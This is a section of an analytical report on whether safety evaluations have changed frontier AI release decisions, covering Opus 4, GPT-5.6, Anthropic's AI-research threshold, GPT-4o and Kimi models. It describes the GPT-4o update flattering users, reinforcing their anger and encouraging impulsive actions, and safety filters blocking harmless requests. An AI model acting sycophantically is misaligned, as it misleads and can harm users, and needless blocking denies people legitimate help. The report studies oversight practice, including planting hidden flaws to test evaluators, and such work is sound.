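Imperfect results have changed some release decisions, but clear cases are rare. Developers have added safeguards because of inconclusive results, and OpenAI dropped its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests. In other well-documented cases, the developer decided before the result arrived or trusted the wrong result. No outside evaluator's finding is publicly known to have stopped or delayed the release of a major model.

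### Treating an inconclusive result as a fail

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models, without knowing whether the new model needed them. It would need them if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some proxy tests, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that Opus 4 was also better than earlier models at advising novices on making biological weapons, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*.

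Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards even though none of this established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. When it announced the decision, Anthropic explained that its policy required them unless the company had shown that a model was far enough below the threshold. This is precautionary classification, in which an inconclusive result counts as a fail.

Precautionary classification makes sense when safeguards sacrifice little benefit compared with the harm of missing a dangerous model. Suppose the developer in the running example could add safeguards that lower the benefit of a safe model from 10 to 9 and the harm from a dangerous one from 200 to 20. With a 10% chance of danger, releasing the model with safeguards has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 20 = 6.1, compared with 0 for holding it. The safeguards are worth adding if the chance of danger is above about 0.6%. A pass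 on Test A lowers the chance of danger only to 2.4%, so the developer should still use the safeguards.

Cheap safeguards also reduce the value of better evaluations. In this example, the value of Test A falls from 4.1 to 0.8, and the value of perfect information falls from 9 to 2.9. These figures hold only if the safeguards work as well as the developer expects.

Opus 4's results probably had little effect on the choice of safeguards. After releasing Sonnet 3.7 in February, Anthropic had decided to put the stronger safeguards on its next top model even if it hadn't established that they were necessary. It wanted to be ready in time and to start finding faults in the protections. Sonnet 3.7's results therefore had more influence. They were below the threshold but showed some improvement on tasks related to biological weapons.

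Anthropic would have kept the safeguards if it had firmly established that Opus 4 was over the threshold. A firm finding that the model was well below it could have let Anthropic remove them, which would have saved some computing costs and stopped the filters from blocking users' harmless requests by mistake.

Anthropic later discovered that its filters against biological weapons had not run on its contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A better evaluation of Opus 4 wouldn't have revealed the gap, because the fault was in how Anthropic applied the safeguards.

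### GPT-5.6: one precaution and one clear result

OpenAI also used precautionary classification for GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes four tests of skills that a novice would need to create a known biological threat. For each test, the table shows the best score by any of the three models and the score that OpenAI takes as a sign of High capability.

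| Test | Questions | Best score | Sign of High capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 350 | 55.5% | 31% |
| Correcting published lab procedures | 108 | 43.5% | 54% |
| Hands-on lab knowledge | 60 | 84.1% | 80% |
| Correcting unpublished lab procedures | 156 | 48.0% | 36.4% |

OpenAI treated all three models as High because three of the four scores were above the mark. The evidence was weaker than that count suggests:

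- **Two tests may no longer separate the best models.** On the last two tests in the table, GPT-5.6 scored lower than GPT-5.5. OpenAI thought this might be noise in tests that had become too easy to measure further progress.
- **One score was close to the mark.** The 84.1% counts every refusal as a correct answer. With only 60 questions, the margin of error is about 9 points, so a lead of 4 points could be chance.
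- **The marks are uncertain too.** OpenAI set the 54% mark from the scores of 19 scientists and the 36.4% mark from the scores of 12.

OpenAI said its conclusion might change based on laboratory studies of how much the models help people. Such studies measure the danger more directly. Reassuring results could have let OpenAI relax its biology safeguards, while worrying results would have confirmed its earlier decision.

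All three models clearly passed the threshold for a High cybersecurity rating, so the rating was not a precaution. Sol solved 96.7% of a set of difficult hacking challenges. It was harder to judge whether Sol had reached the Critical level. OpenAI concluded that it hadn't, because Sol spent days attacking widely used, well-defended software without producing a working attack of critical severity.

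Outside testers disagreed somewhat about how much Sol had improved. Irregular, a security company, found it about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5 or slightly better. AISI found a larger difference. Sol completed a simulated attack on a company network in 7 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 7% of the time.

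OpenAI thus applied a different standard of proof at each level. It gave the models a High rating in biology without firm proof, but ruled out a Critical rating in cybersecurity because Sol's attacks had failed. Tests give only a lower bound on ability, so a failed attack is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability than a successful attack is that it has one. A month later, when OpenAI couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical, it took precautions at that level too.

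The cybersecurity rating changed little for Sol, because OpenAI had already treated GPT-5.5 and two earlier models as High. It mattered more for Terra and Luna, because OpenAI had never before rated a smaller model in a family High in any area. Sol's stronger hacking safeguards blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, but OpenAI acknowledged that they could also interfere with harmless work.

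### A threshold met by expectation

In November 2026 Anthropic acted even further ahead of the evidence, declaring that it had met its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research because of what it expected from future models. Anthropic meets this threshold if it observes or expects a doubling in its pace of progress, and if AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces how Anthropic's public position changed:

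- **14 August:** Anthropic's risk report, which covered the period to 15 July, said the pace had increased by a factor of less than 2. METR later calculated that figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97.
- **26 October:** In the filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- **2 November:** Anthropic added that it had already failed to notice one in time, and that it might be about to meet the threshold.
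- **9 November:** Anthropic said that it didn't consider its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, but that it was uncertain.
- **10 November:** In Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on expected models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

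The last two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

Anthropic might have had to wait a long time for measurements to settle the question. A factor of 1.97 is almost exactly at the threshold, and METR's later range for the speed-up, 1.3 to 3, includes it. METR thought Anthropic might have crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't. Benchmark scores also come only after the research that produced the models, so a company that waits for them will act late.

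Outsiders can't check a decision based on private forecasts. METR said Anthropic's redactions prevented it from discussing some material, including forecasts for future models. The filing doesn't specify which models Anthropic had in mind, how much faster it expected progress to become, or when. A company preparing to sell shares also has a legal reason to disclose risks early, so the declaration may not reflect caution about safety.

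The declaration came the day after Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and its sister model, Fable 5.2, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), so it didn't stop a release. On 10 November the company was still considering what meeting the threshold implied. Its policy calls for recording critical AI development work and using AI to look for threats from both staff and AI systems.

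The declaration may have contributed to the 14-day wait and the postponed training run that Anthropic announced on 30 November, but Amodei had been calling for a slowdown since September. If Anthropic had concluded in July that it had crossed the threshold, it could have started these measures up to four months earlier.

### When OpenAI trusted the wrong result

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the clearest case of a developer discounting a warning that turned out to be right. The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually. Automated tests of the combined version generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it.

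Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI had researchers working on related issues, but its release process didn't include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had to weigh the testers' impressions against the measured results, and chose to release the update because users liked it.

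OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was reinforcing users' doubts and anger and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company later said the release was "the wrong call".

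Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and the user trial overrule the testers. The trial was badly suited to finding this problem because it measured whether people liked the model, and people often like being flattered. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the update, so the trial shared a bias with the training. The testers' impressions were vague but less likely to share that bias.

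A sycophancy test before release could have spared users up to five days of sycophantic responses. OpenAI could also have waited a few days to investigate what was bothering the testers, though it described its choice as releasing the update or withholding it. Waiting would have had little downside, because users already had a working version. The company limited the harm by noticing the problem quickly and restoring that version.

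In response to the mistake, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its process and block releases over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when the evidence was qualitative and user ratings were good. Its decision 17 months later to drop GPT-6.1 Astra was consistent with that promise, though the earlier mistake may not have been the reason.

### Changing the model instead of the release

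A developer can also respond to a danger by training the model differently. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced that it had removed hacking material from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained with the hacking material, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

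The change doubled the model's failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor. The change may do little to hinder an attacker who can try again. If attempts were independent, a model that succeeds 81% of the time would succeed at least once in two attempts 96% of the time.

It isn't clear that a test result led to this change. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot had found hacking material in its training data and practice tasks. The comparison between the two versions measured the effect of removing that material, so Moonshot must already have decided at least to try removing it. The result could still have influenced the release, since Moonshot might have held the model back or removed more material if the score had barely changed.

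Better evidence could have mattered more here than in the GPT-4o case because Moonshot planned to let people download K3.1 Pro. The release would be irreversible, and users could train the missing skills back in. Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing a downloadable model that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". To judge whether K3.1 Pro met that aim, Moonshot needed to compare it with other companies' best models as well as with its own earlier versions.

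### Have outside evaluators stopped a release?

An outside result on Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, arrived just before the model's irreversible release. The British and American government institutes, AISI and CAISI, published a preliminary assessment on 23 July 2026. According to Forkast, it found that K3's safeguards hadn't prevented the model from carrying out offensive hacking. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Moonshot made the model available to download four days later, as it had already promised.

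The assessment wasn't necessarily a reason to stop. The Decoder reports that Chinese downloadable models remained well behind the leading American ones at hacking, although AISI warned that the growing abilities of such models created a lasting risk of misuse. Three months later, Moonshot removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro. The findings may have encouraged this, but Moonshot may also have been responding to wider concern about AI hacking or anticipating the export controls that China proposed in October.

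Outsiders appear to have had more influence over safeguards and reports than over release dates. Their impressions of Opus 4 contributed to Anthropic's doubts about that model. METR criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and later said, in May, that it expected the company to revise the public version. By then Opus 4.6, the most capable model the report covered, had been available for three months. METR's inconclusive test of GPT-5.6 Sol didn't prevent that model's release either.

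### What the cases leave out

Published cases are a small and unrepresentative sample of release decisions. Business Standard notes that much safety testing stays inside the companies, where it lets them find weaknesses and change safeguards before release. If a developer fixes a problem before releasing a model, the public may never learn that an evaluation mattered, so published cases could understate the influence of evaluations. They could also overstate it, because developers have a reason to publicise decisions that make them look careful and keep quiet about warnings they ignored.

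Even a complete record of decisions wouldn't show what developers would have done without the results. Anthropic might have put the same safeguards on Opus 4 even if it had never tested the model. Conversely, a developer may fix a problem because it expects an evaluator to find it, in which case the evaluation changed the model even if it found nothing.

The number of changed decisions is also a poor measure of their value. In the version of the running example with a 3% chance of danger, the developer releases the model unless it fails Test A. Out of 1,000 models, the test would change 121 decisions, holding back 24 dangerous models and 97 safe ones. An observer often couldn't tell the dangerous models from the safe ones, because a model that the developer holds back does no public harm either way. The GPT-4o update is unusually informative because OpenAI released it and learned that the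 warning had been right.

### How to measure the effect

A developer could measure the effect of evaluations by recording what it intends to do before the results arrive:

1. Before the main evaluation, each person involved in the decision privately records their preferred action and their estimate of the chance of danger.
2. They also record what they would do after each possible result. If their answer is always the same, the evaluation can't change their decision.
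3. An outside auditor stores these records so that nobody can alter them later.
4. After the results arrive, the same people record their new estimates and the final decision.

The difference between the first and last steps shows how much the results changed people's minds, if nothing else important happened in between. The developer could then combine the estimates with payoffs to calculate what the results were worth. The developer should make the first record before anyone sees preliminary scores, because those scores can change the intended decision.

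The main weakness is that people may not record their true intentions. Someone who wants to look cautious could write "hold" while expecting to release the model. Asking people to estimate the probability of release, then checking those estimates against what the company did, would make such answers easier to detect.

A single developer would also take years to collect enough decisions. If Test A changed 12.1% of release decisions, a developer would have a 28% chance of seeing no changes in ten releases and a 2% chance in 30. Developers could get an answer sooner by pooling their records through an auditor, who could publish the totals without identifying companies.

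An experiment with separate review panels would produce results faster. Researchers could randomly assign experts to two groups and give both the same information about a model, except that only one group would see the outside evaluator's report. If 30% of reviewers without the report and 60% of those with it recommended holding the model, about 40 reviewers per group would usually be enough to detect the difference. The real decision-makers would still see everything, so the experiment wouldn't make the release less safe. But reviewers who face no commercial pressure may respond more strongly to a warning than a company's leaders would.

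To learn whether evaluation results improve release decisions rather than just change them, researchers need cases where they know the right answer. A developer could train some models with a hidden but contained flaw and others without one, and put them all through its normal evaluation and review. Neither the evaluators nor the decision-makers would know which models had the flaw. This would show how often evaluators found the flaw and how often the company acted on their finding. The error rates would apply only to similar flaws, since a planted flaw may be easier to find than an accidental one.
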